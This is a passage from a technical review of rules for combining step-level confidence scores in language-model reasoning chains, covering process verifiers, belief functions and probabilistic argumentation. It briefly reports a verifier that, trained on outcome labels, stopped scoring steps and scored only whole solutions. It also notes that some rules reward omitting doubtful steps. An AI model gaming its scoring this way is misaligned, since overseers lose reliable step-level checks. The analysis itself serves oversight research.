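For scores between 0 and 1, the minimum is the upper Fréchet bound, the highest chain confidence that the step confidences allow. It doesn't account for small doubts that accumulate, so a chain of 100 steps at 0.99 each also gets 0.99. The usual argument for the minimum is that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* states this more exactly, saying that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the chain's confidence equals the lowest step confidence.

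The minimum also depends on how the text is divided into steps. If the model wrote step 4 as two smaller steps with a confidence of 0.894 each, their product would still be 0.80, but the chain's minimum would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. Noise in the scores lowers the minimum, because in a long chain the lowest score probably belongs to a step that the verifier happened to underrate. If every step deserves 0.90 and the verifier's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of five scores will average about 0.87, and the lowest of 100 about 0.82.

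The minimum is exact in the second column because each score covers everything up to that point, so the lowest score is also the last one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses scores of this kind, and its training experiments show a practical problem with taking the minimum. The training data recorded only whether each solution's final answer was right. At first, each solution's overall score was the verifier's lowest score for any opening part of it. The verifier soon stopped evaluating the steps and gave a meaningful score only to the complete solution, with a trivial value for everything before it, because the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is right.

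The remedy was a weighted average, in which a stretch with error probability p gets a weight proportional to exp(p/α). A very small α reproduces the weakest-link rule, and a very large α gives a plain average. The main experiments used α = 1, which gives the stretch most likely to be wrong at most 2.7 times the weight of the least likely, so the rule is much closer to an average than its name suggests. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained this way scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, the test of finding mistakes in solutions, while the best competing method that also used no human step labels scored 38.1. In a separate experiment with cleaner labels, derived from human judgments, the best setting was α = 0.2, which is considerably closer to the weakest-link rule.

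### The last step

If each score forecasts whether the final answer will be right, the last score is the natural choice because it draws on the most evidence. Suppose the model starts with the ordinary timetable, and the forecast falls to 0.30. The model then corrects for the holiday, and the forecast rises to 0.90. The minimum would still be 0.30, even though the model has fixed the mistake.

A low forecast also doesn't reliably identify the faulty step. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts from a network trained alongside a model to predict the model's success on mathematics problems. The forecast fell when the reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it.

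Several verifier systems use the last step's score as the overall score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does this when choosing among candidate solutions, and it is the default among the five rules in the software library Scorio. This turns a process verifier into an outcome verifier, since the intermediate scores no longer affect the result. It is a bad choice if each score concerns only its own step. In the train example, the overall score would be 0.95, the confidence that the model worked out the arrival time correctly from the earlier claims, and would not reflect the doubt about whether a holiday timetable applies.

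### The average

The average of marginal step confidences is the expected share of steps that are sound, so an average of 0.92 means that about 4.6 of the five steps should be sound. The average is less sensitive to noise than the minimum. If the verifier's score for step 4 is too low by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.02, but the minimum falls by the full 0.10.

The same property makes an average bad at catching a single fatal error. If the confidence in step 4 were 0.05, the product would be 0.04 and the minimum 0.05, but the average would still be 0.77. In a chain of 100 steps, one step that is certainly wrong lowers the average by at most 0.01. *TrajSelector* (2025) nevertheless uses the arithmetic mean to choose among solutions. This use is less risky because the choice depends only on how the candidates' averages compare. The winning average is still not the probability that the solution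 is right.

The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes most of the penalty for length but keeps some sensitivity to a very bad step. In the train example it is 0.92, and it would drop to 0.53 if the confidence in step 4 were 0.05. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for picking the best of eight solutions to problems with images, and the geometric mean was the best or close to it throughout. As a chain confidence, however, 0.92 is as far above the Fréchet range as the arithmetic mean is.

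### What comparisons of process verifiers found

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on how the verifier was trained. In their view, the last score is best for verifiers trained on forecast labels, and the product or the minimum is best for those trained on labels of step correctness, whether from people or from a judge model. This fits what the scores mean, but the detailed results only partly support it. The table shows how often five of the verifiers picked a right answer from eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over seven mathematics and science tests.

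| Verifier | Training labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Forecasts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Forecasts | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Forecasts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Forecasts that agree with a judge model | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

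Of the three verifiers trained on forecasts alone, only the first did best with the last score. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, that verifier did about as well with the last score (69.3%) as with the product (69.5%). Most of the gaps in the average results are around one percentage point, but some gaps on individual tests are large. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the RLHFlow verifier picked a right answer from the larger model's solutions 84.6% of the time with the product and 71.7% with the last score.

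The minimum and last-step rules often give the same score because the final step is often the lowest-scoring one. The final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions for four of the publicly available verifiers that Zhang and colleagues examined. The choice of rule also mattered less than the quality of the verifier. Taking the most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, which is higher than every figure in the table except those for the product and minimum with the last verifier.

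Other studies also disagree about the best rule. In *SPARE* (2025), the last score did best, while the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than an outcome verifier. The paper links its disagreement with earlier work to differences in how the training labels were made. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product on solutions from three small models. The average accuracies were 40.7% for the last score and 40.6% for the product with one model, 24.7% and 23.7% with another, and 42.1% for both rules with the third. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average did slightly better than the minimum, and the highest score did poorly. The researchers still chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

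Two rules can be about equally accurate and still choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied several rules to the same verifier scores for sets of 32 solutions. With one Qwen verifier, the product and the geometric mean each led to the right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On 500 harder problems, the product did so on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. But the two rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones, so an overseer who cares about the reasoning as well as the answer can't treat them as equivalent.

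Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, had the verifier score the shortened version, and replaced another candidate with it. In all 14 combinations of seven verifiers and two problem sets, the selected solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap was 10.1 points between the product and the minimum, and 12.7 between the product and the last score. For the Qwen verifier, the differences were only one or two points and could be due to chance.

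Deleting any step with a score below 1 raises the product if the other scores stay the same. In the train example, deleting step 4 would raise the product from 0.64 to 0.80, although the model would have skipped the most doubtful part of its reasoning. The geometric mean would rise only from 0.92 to 0.95, and the last score would not change. The minimum would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, so it can also reward leaving out the weakest step. Any of these rules therefore needs to be combined with a separate check that the argument is complete.

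### Training a model through the product or the minimum

So far the rules have combined scores that already exist. Wu and colleagues instead used the product and the minimum to train a model to state its confidence, and the two rules taught it different habits. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution as a series of claims, each with a stated confidence. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right. A rule combined the claim confidences into one number p, and the model received the reward

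2py − p²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true chance of a right answer, so the model has a reason to get the combined number right.

The product does not determine the confidence assigned to each claim. Ten claims at 0.80 multiply to 0.11, a reasonable overall confidence for a solution that is probably wrong, but nine claims at 1 and one at 0.11 would receive the same reward. In practice, the confidences within a solution tended to rise and fall together, and those for individual claims were often too high even when the product was about right.

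For the minimum to be 0.11, the model has to give at least one claim a confidence of 0.11. This encourages it to single out the claim most likely to be wrong. The reward doesn't directly affect the other confidences as long as they stay above the lowest. In one solution from the model trained this way, two claims had a confidence of 1 and the third had 0.95, with a note that the question's wording was open to interpretation.

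Wu and colleagues tested both versions on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each claim was correct, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Training rule | AUROC, whole solution | Calibration error, whole solution | AUROC, single claims | Calibration error, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.883 | 0.166 | 0.741 | 0.311 |
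| Minimum | 0.863 | 0.220 | 0.788 | 0.258 |

Training through the product gave better confidence estimates for whole solutions, and training through the minimum gave better estimates for single claims. Both versions beat the original model, whose AUROC was 0.715 for whole solutions and 0.617 for claims. But a calibration error of 0.26 or 0.31 is large. An overseer could use the claim confidences to decide which claims to check first, but shouldn't read them as probabilities.

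## Belief functions: keeping ignorance apart from doubt

Multiplying, averaging and taking the minimum all start from one number per step, and that number can obscure how much evidence supports it. Suppose the 0.80 for step 4 of the train example (a holiday timetable applies) comes from a checker that was right in 800 of 1,000 similar cases. A second checker has handled only three such cases and was right each time. An overseer who starts from even odds might also give the second checker 0.80, since three successes are too few to justify more. Another hundred tests would barely change the first score but could change the second substantially.

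Belief functions generalise probability to distinguish ignorance from doubt. They can leave some weight uncommitted between a claim and its denial. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) argues that ordinary classifiers need something similar, because their outputs must add up to 1 across the categories even when the network has no evidence for any of them. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, call this lack of evidence vacuity and distinguish it from discord, where the evidence conflicts.

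### Mass, belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. As Fung and Chong (2013) explain in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, it starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m gives each set of possibilities a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Weight on a set with several members means that the evidence points to the set without favouring any member. Two numbers then follow for any claim A:

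Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

The belief, Bel(A), is the weight of evidence that establishes A. The plausibility, Pl(A), is the weight that does not rule A out. If all the weight is on single possibilities, the two are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

For a coin known to be fair, heads and tails each get a mass of 0.5. For a coin of unknown fairness, *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) puts a mass of 1 on the set {heads, tails}, so heads has belief 0 and plausibility 1. A single probability for heads would likely be 0.5 for both coins.

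Evidence can also be partly specific. Suppose a train leaves at 14:10, 14:25 or 14:40, and a blurred photograph of the timetable justifies a mass of 0.5 on 14:40, 0.3 on "14:25 or 14:40", and 0.2 on all three times. The belief in 14:40 is 0.5 and its plausibility is 1. The belief that the train leaves after 14:10 is 0.8, which includes the 0.3 that the evidence doesn't divide between 14:25 and 14:40.

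*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting rule that an overseer can use to set the masses for the two checkers. After r successes and s failures, the rule assigns a mass of r/(r + s + 2) to the claim and s/(r + s + 2) to its denial, and leaves 2/(r + s + 2) uncommitted. Splitting the uncommitted mass equally between the claim and its denial gives 0.80 for both checkers.

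If the other four steps keep their original conditional confidences, and the remainder of each counts as doubt, the product of those confidences is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.804. Multiplying this by the belief and the plausibility of step 4 gives the lower and upper bounds for the whole chain.

| Record of the checker for step 4 | Weight for | Weight against | Uncommitted | Belief and plausibility that the chain is sound |
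|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 800 of 1,000 cases | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Right in 3 of 3 cases | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 and 0.80 |

The midpoint of the second interval is 0.64, the same as the ordinary product. An overseer who requires 0.60 before relying on a result could accept the first chain and hold back the second until someone has checked the holiday calendar. That check would reduce the interval to a single value.

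### Witnesses and steps

The theory's standard way to combine evidence is Dempster's rule. For two mass functions m_1 and m_2,

m(A) = [the sum of m_1(B) × m_2(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K),

where K is the total weight on pairs that have no overlap and so contradict each other. Dividing by 1 − K makes the remaining weights add up to 1.

Take again the two independent sources for the holiday timetable, which together leave a doubt of only 0.04. In the terms of this theory, each has a mass of 0.8 for the claim and 0.2 uncommitted, meaning that it is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise tells the overseer nothing. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.96. (If each source's 0.2 counted against the claim, the answer would be 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.)

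The calculation is different when two steps must both be sound. If one source supports the departure time with a mass of 0.8 and another supports the holiday timetable with 0.8, the belief that both claims are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Confidence falls because an extra step adds another claim that could be false, whereas witnesses who agree raise confidence in the claim they share.

Dempster's rule can give either answer, depending on what the masses are assigned to. The two steps have four possible combinations of true and false. The first mass goes to the combinations in which the departure time is right, and the second to those in which the holiday timetable applies. These sets share only the combination in which both steps are true, which receives a mass of 0.64. The mistake is to treat each step's confidence as evidence that the whole chain is sound. The table shows the effect when every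 step has a confidence of 0.8.

| Number of scores | Independent witnesses to one claim | Independent steps that must all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.9999999 | 0.11 |

Treating each step's score as separate evidence for the answer makes longer chains look more reliable. The five scores in the train example would combine to 0.9999995, even though the least certain step has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

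Falkenhainer's *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (2013) describes an early reasoning program that uses Dempster's rule only when several lines of support lead to the same claim. When several claims must all hold, the program uses the lower Fréchet bound as the support for all of them holding and the largest doubt about any one claim as the weight against. For the train example, this gives the same range as before, 0.59 to 0.80. When one claim implies another, the program multiplies the belief in the first by the strength of the implication to get the belief in the second.

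Real arguments often mix the two structures. If two independent sources support step 4, the overseer should first combine them, which raises the belief in that step to 0.96, and then multiply by 0.804, the belief in the other steps, to get 0.77. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend products or sums of doubts for general use in safety cases, partly because a claim may rest on several subclaims that address the same concern in different ways, which should raise confidence in the claim.

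### Discounting and subjective logic

An overseer may also doubt the source of a score, and discounting turns that distrust into uncommitted weight. In the version that Xu and Smets (2013) use in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*, each source has a credibility α between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies every committed weight by α and moves the lost weight to the set of all possibilities. If a judge model with credibility 0.75 assigns step 4 a weight of 0.80 for and 0.20 against, the discounted weights are 0.60 for, 0.15 against and 0.25 uncommitted.

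Audun Jøsang's subjective logic builds on these ideas. It represents confidence in a claim as an opinion (b, d, u, a), where belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u add up to 1. The base rate, a, is the probability the claim would get without any evidence, and the opinion's expected probability is b + a × u. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracking trust in neural networks, lists three families of operations on opinions: fusion, for several sources on one claim; trust discounting, for a source known only through another source; and inference from one claim to another.

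Discounting applies to a chain of referrals, which is easy to confuse with a chain of reasoning. The formula in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) multiplies a source's belief and disbelief by the overseer's trust in that source, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Suppose the overseer's trust in a judge is 0.8 belief and 0.2 disbelief, and the judge's opinion of a step is the same. The result is 0.64 belief, 0.16 disbelief and 0.20 uncertainty, because an unreliable judge leaves the overseer ignorant about the step. If a chain instead has two steps with these opinions, and both must be sound, the result is 0.64 belief and 0.36 disbelief, because one unsound step makes the chain unsound.

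In subjective logic, conjunction combines opinions about claims that must all hold. It multiplies their expected probabilities and leaves part of the result as uncertainty. If each step has a base rate of 1/2 and step 4 is poorly tested, with a belief of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.40, the train chain gets a belief of 0.638, a disbelief of 0.196 and an uncertainty of 0.166. The expected probability is 0.64, as before. But the belief is well above the 0.48 in the table of checkers, because this form of conjunction moves some uncommitted weight into belief to make the expected probabilities multiply. An overseer therefore shouldn't read 0.638 as a worst case.

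Deduction carries confidence from a premise to a conclusion. For ordinary probabilities, it amounts to

Pr(conclusion) = Pr(premise) × Pr(conclusion | premise true) + Pr(premise false) × Pr(conclusion | premise false).

The last factor matters when a flawed chain can still reach the right answer. If the premise is that all five steps are sound, this factor is the recovery rate r from the discussion of the product rule.

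Herd and colleagues use deduction for every link in a safety argument. In their illustrative example, a true premise gives the conclusion 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty, and a false premise gives it full disbelief. Even when the evidence at the bottom is certain, the top claim gets only 0.86 belief, with 0.14 uncertainty, because each inference adds uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, the top claim gets 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The example shows how the calculation works but doesn't test whether the results are accurate.

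### When sources contradict each other

Lotfi Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule uses the example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that is left, which raises the tumour's weight to 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

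Defenders can answer that the inputs cause the problem. Each doctor puts no weight on the other's main diagnosis and leaves none uncommitted, in effect claiming that this diagnosis is impossible. If both claims are true, only the tumour remains, and multiplying the doctors' probabilities and rescaling gives the same result. Discounting each doctor to a credibility of 0.9 gives much more sensible weights of about 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, with 0.05 uncommitted.

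Other responses change the rule. Yager's rule moves the conflicting weight to the set of all possibilities, so the doctors' disagreement becomes 0.9999 ignorance. Xu and Smets skip the division and keep the conflict as a separate quantity, which an overseer could use as a warning. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) says that such results have prompted a large literature on managing conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of competing rules as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

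Zadeh's example matters most when several judges assess the same step. Masses about different steps conflict only if the steps' claims exclude each other. In the train example, the departure time and the holiday timetable can both be right, so K is 0 and all these rules give the same belief for the chain.

### Evidence that is not independent

Dempster's rule requires independent evidence. If the second timetable source copied the first, the rule still raises the belief to 0.96, although it should stay at 0.80. Subjective logic includes cumulative fusion for independent evidence and averaging fusion for dependent evidence. Under the counting rule above, an opinion of 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty corresponds to eight successes in eight trials. Cumulative fusion adds two such records to get 16 successes and a belief of 0.89, while averaging fusion leaves the belief at 0.80. Someone still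 has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it often isn't, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model.

The problem can arise even when the observations come from separate trials. Fung and Chong imagine a die and two sensors, one that reports whether a throw is odd or even and another that reports whether it is high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3). Over many throws, the first sensor reports half odd and half even, and over a separate run of throws, the second reports half high and half low. Dempster's rule then assigns a belief and plausibility of exactly 0.25 to rolling a 2, and the same to rolling a 5. But the reports are consistent with a die that never lands on 2 and with one that lands on 2 half the time, so the rule has produced the false precision that belief functions were supposed to prevent. The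 throws were separate, but both sets came from the same die with the same unknown bias.

Language models can easily produce this kind of double counting, since one model often writes the reasoning and then checks it. Falkenhainer describes the problem for circular support, where claim B supports C, C supports D and D supports B, so B gains belief from evidence that came from B itself. His program rejects such loops. Similarly, if A implies B and B implies C, adding a direct link from A to C raises the belief in C without adding any information. A model that restates its conclusion in a final "verification" step could have the same effect on an overseer who counts that step as independent evidence.

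### What the interval means

Judea Pearl argued that a belief function measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. On this reading, which Rolf Haenni's probabilistic argumentation systems adopt explicitly, the 0.48 in the train example is the probability that the evidence establishes every step. That probability is worth knowing, but it complicates calibration. If the interval is meant to contain the true success rate, 0.48 to 0.80 is equally compatible with a rate of 0.50 and a rate of 0.78. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate, so tests have to reward narrow intervals as well as correct ones.

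Pearl also objected to the usual way of writing if-then rules as belief functions, because it gives bad answers when rules are chained. Suppose a model assigns a mass of 1 to the rule that holiday trains run in the afternoon, and 0.9 to the rule that afternoon trains are direct. Chaining the rules gives a belief of 0.9 that a holiday train is direct. But the 0.9 might describe afternoon trains in general, while every holiday train stops along the way. Conditional probability avoids this error because it uses the probability that a train is direct given that it is a holiday train. A user of belief functions can likewise assign a mass to each link under those specific conditions, but this gives up the convenience of chaining general rules.

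Pearl also complained that belief functions can violate reasoning by cases. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and nothing is known about a second. The belief that they will match is 0, and the plausibility is 1. Whether the second coin lands heads or tails, Dempster's rule then gives a match a belief of 0.5. The belief stays at 0 until someone looks at the second coin, even though it is certain to rise to 0.5 when they do.

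Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin traced such puzzles to two ways of understanding belief functions. One treats belief and plausibility as bounds on an unknown probability. On this view, the coins might be connected, so the probability of a match could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even after the second coin lands heads. The other treats a belief function as a summary of evidence, to be combined with independent evidence, and gives 0.5 for a match. They considered both views coherent but warned against mixing them. They held that Dempster's rule suits only the second. An overseer who reads 0.48 to 0.80 as bounds on a probability, and then uses Dempster's rule to add another checker's verdict, is mixing the two views.

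### Tests in safety arguments

Safety engineers have applied belief functions to long arguments for years, so their experience is the closest precedent for reasoning chains. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, six of which used belief functions or closely related techniques. They reproduced the published examples where possible, then varied them to look for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods, including five of the six based on belief functions. The sixth had no worked example they could reproduce. They also found counterexamples for methods based on Bayesian networks and weighted averages.

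In one type of counterexample described by Bloomfield and Rushby, 19 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, but the main claim still gets a high score. In another, the score depends on how the argument is divided. Averaging two subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50 gives 0.725, but replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 0.95 each raises the average to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the second example contrived, because smaller bodies of evidence should get lower confidence. They answer the first by requiring people to check that every subclaim is true before calculating anything. That works for a safety case that experts spend months reviewing, but an overseer of a language model usually wants the number because nobody has checked every step.

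Bloomfield and Rushby find belief functions plausible for weighing evidence but poor at representing the logical reasoning built on it. They see these methods as attempts to judge the logic, the counterarguments and the strength of the evidence all at once. This objection is less serious for an overseer who uses belief functions only to score individual steps and then multiplies conditional confidences.

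Graydon and Holloway found little direct evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results. The best evidence came from an experiment on a belief-function method by Cyra and Górski, in which 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. The students' judgments typically differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier judgments (0.62 to 1.03 points). But Cyra and Górski used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, and agreement between the students and the method doesn't show that either is right.

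### Uses with language models

Most recent applications of belief functions to language models combine parallel evidence. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Dempster's rule in debates among several models. It measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, turns the similarities into belief masses, and uses the combined masses to adjust how each model generates its next answer. These masses describe how much a model should consult the other models, not the probability that an answer is right, and the rule combines opinions within a round of debate rather than successive steps of an argument.

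In *EviRank*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a modified rule to models that recommend products. For each position in a ranked list, they combine three signals: how clearly the model distinguishes neighbouring items, how concentrated its attention is, and how its output probabilities change from one position to the next. They treat the signals as independent, although all three come from a single run of the model. They state that their final confidence scores are not probabilities of being correct.

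In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues use the theory to separate conflict from ignorance, which a single probability can't do. They treat each internal feature feeding a model's output layer as evidence for or against the possible outputs, and combine the features with Dempster's rule. Hallucinations tended to show high conflict, while failures on unfamiliar kinds of input showed high ignorance. The two measures gave relative improvements in AUROC of 10.4% and 7.5% over strong baselines. An overseer could, for example, respond to conflict by resolving the contradiction and to ignorance by gathering more information. But the method combines features within one prediction and doesn't calculate how doubt about one step affects the next.

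*InfoGatherer* (2026) does combine evidence both ways. It answers medical and legal questions by retrieving documents and asking the user for missing facts. A language model builds a graph linking possible answers to intermediate conditions and observable facts, and assigns masses to each link based on the retrieved passages. When several passages concern the same link, the system combines their masses with Yager's rule, which treats conflict between them as ignorance. It then passes belief along the links to the possible answers. To decide when to stop, it splits each uncommitted mass equally among the answers that mass covers, and gives a final answer once one answer reaches 0.85.

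The table shows how often this system found the right answer, compared with a version that used ordinary probabilities in the same graph.

| Model and subject | Belief masses | Ordinary probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, law | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, medicine | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 64.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 68.1% | 64.2% |

The version with belief masses also needed slightly fewer questions in every case. Part of its advantage may come from the other version assigning equal probabilities whenever the documents didn't supply a number. A language model simulated the user, so conversations with real people might go differently.

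This is the best evidence here for passing belief functions through several linked claims, but it is weak support for using them on reasoning chains. The links in *InfoGatherer* connect facts about a case, such as a symptom and a disease, not steps in a model's reasoning. The comparison also changes how the system represents evidence on every link, so it can't separate the benefit of combining passages from the benefit of passing belief along the graph. It measures the accuracy of the final answers, not of the intervals. No evaluation of these four systems tests whether an interval such as 0.48 to 0.80, calculated from a model's own steps, predicts success better than the plain product of 0.64.

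## Probabilistic argumentation: following the structure of support and attack

Written reasoning contains objections and asides as well as steps that must all hold and evidence for a single claim, and some steps depend on others. In the train example, steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1, because the departure and journey times matter only if the model has identified the right train. Step 4, the holiday timetable, doesn't depend on any earlier step, and step 5 depends on all four. If the model also states with a confidence of 0.60 that the train has a dining car, multiplying all six confidences lowers the overall confidence from 0.64 to 0.39, although the dining car doesn't affect the arrival time.

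An argument graph records which claims support or attack which others, and confidence passes only along those links. The claim about the dining car has no link to the arrival time, so the confidence stays at 0.64.

The graph can also represent a claim that the model derives in two ways. Suppose the model gets the holiday timetable from the railway's calendar, with a confidence of 0.80, and then derives it again from a list of public holidays and the railway's policy for them, with a confidence of 0.70. Either derivation is enough on its own, so if they fail independently, the confidence in step 4 rises to 1 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.94. The other four steps still multiply to 0.804, so the confidence in the chain rises to 0.76. Multiplying all six numbers would instead lower it to 0.45, even though the second derivation supports the claim.

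Two derivations may also share a premise. Here, both might rely on the model having read the travel date correctly. If that reading is right with probability 0.95, and the rest of each derivation fails independently, the confidence in step 4 is

0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.80/0.95) × (1 − 0.70/0.95)] = 0.91,

and the chain gets 0.73 instead of 0.76.

### Attacks between arguments

Most formal work on attack builds on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which records only which arguments attack which and ignores their content. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by some member. The most cautious way to choose such a set produces the grounded extension. It starts by accepting every argument that has no attacker. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose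 attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

Argument A is that the holiday timetable applies because the calendar lists the day. Argument B, that the calendar looks like last year's, attacks A. Argument C, that the page carries this year's date, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and defeats B, which restores A. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either of them, the grounded extension contains neither.

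Probabilities in this framework can represent uncertainty about the structure of the graph or about how far to believe the arguments in it (Hunter, 2022). *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes modelling the first kind, known as the constellations approach, as useful when one party to a debate doesn't know which arguments the other party has.

*Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks* (Li, Oren and Norman, 2012) gives each argument and each attack a probability p of existing. The probability of a possible graph is the product of p for everything present and 1 − p for everything absent. An argument's overall probability is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which it is accepted. Suppose argument A exists with probability 0.80, the objection B with probability 0.30 and the reply C with probability 0.50, while the attacks between them are certain. A fails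 only if it is missing or if B appears without C, so its probability is 0.80 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.68. The whole train chain would then get 0.55.

The number of possible graphs can double with each uncertain argument, so 30 such arguments can allow more than a billion graphs. Li, Oren and Norman therefore generate graphs at random and count how often the argument survives. By their formula, estimating a probability near one half to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 400 graphs, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 10,000. They assume that arguments appear independently, which they call a critical simplification. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) still makes this assumption in most of its work. Some systems covered in *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) start from a joint distribution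 over all the arguments instead, but someone has to supply that distribution.

The alternative, the epistemic approach, keeps the graph fixed and assigns a degree of belief to each argument. Thimm, in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2012), requires that for every argument A,

1 − [the sum of P(B) over all attackers B] ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B) for each attacker B.

If the beliefs in A's two attackers are 0.20 and 0.30, the belief in A must lie between 0.50 and 0.70. These are the Fréchet bounds again, applied to the event that neither attacker is correct.

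If A has no attackers, the lower limit forces P(A) to be 1. An overseer can't accept this, because a step that nobody has challenged may still be wrong. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, allow weaker constraints, partly to model audiences who doubt an argument without offering a counterargument. They define an argument's probability as the belief that its premises and derivation are both valid, which is close to the idea of a sound step. Without the lower limit, a belief of 0.80 in step 4 only requires any argument attacking it to have a belief of at most 0.20.

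*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) adds a matching rule for support: a claim must be at least as credible as its supporter. If a supporter has probability 0.60 and an attacker has probability 0.15, the claim's probability must then be between 0.60 and 0.85.

The overseer can read the arguments in a finished chain, so uncertainty about belief usually fits better there. Uncertainty about existence is more useful for objections that nobody has raised yet. Both approaches need initial probabilities, which Dung's framework doesn't provide.

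### Support as the probability of a proof

The probabilistic argumentation systems of Rolf Haenni, Jürg Kohlas and their colleagues build arguments from rules and uncertain assumptions. A claim's degree of support is the probability that the true assumptions, together with the rules, prove the claim. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues contrast this theory with most methods for combining logic and probability, which centre on logic, for example by defining probabilities on logical sentences.

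In the train example, each derivation gets its own assumption that it contains no error. A proof that the train arrives at 16:15 needs the assumptions for steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and at least one of the two for step 4. The probability of having such a proof is again 0.76. If both derivations for step 4 rely on the same reading of the date, that reading becomes a single assumption in both proofs, and the calculation counts it only once.

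Rules can also conflict. Kohlas and Monney (2013), in *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning*, discard every combination of assumptions that leads to a contradiction and rescale the rest:

support = (s − k) / (1 − k),

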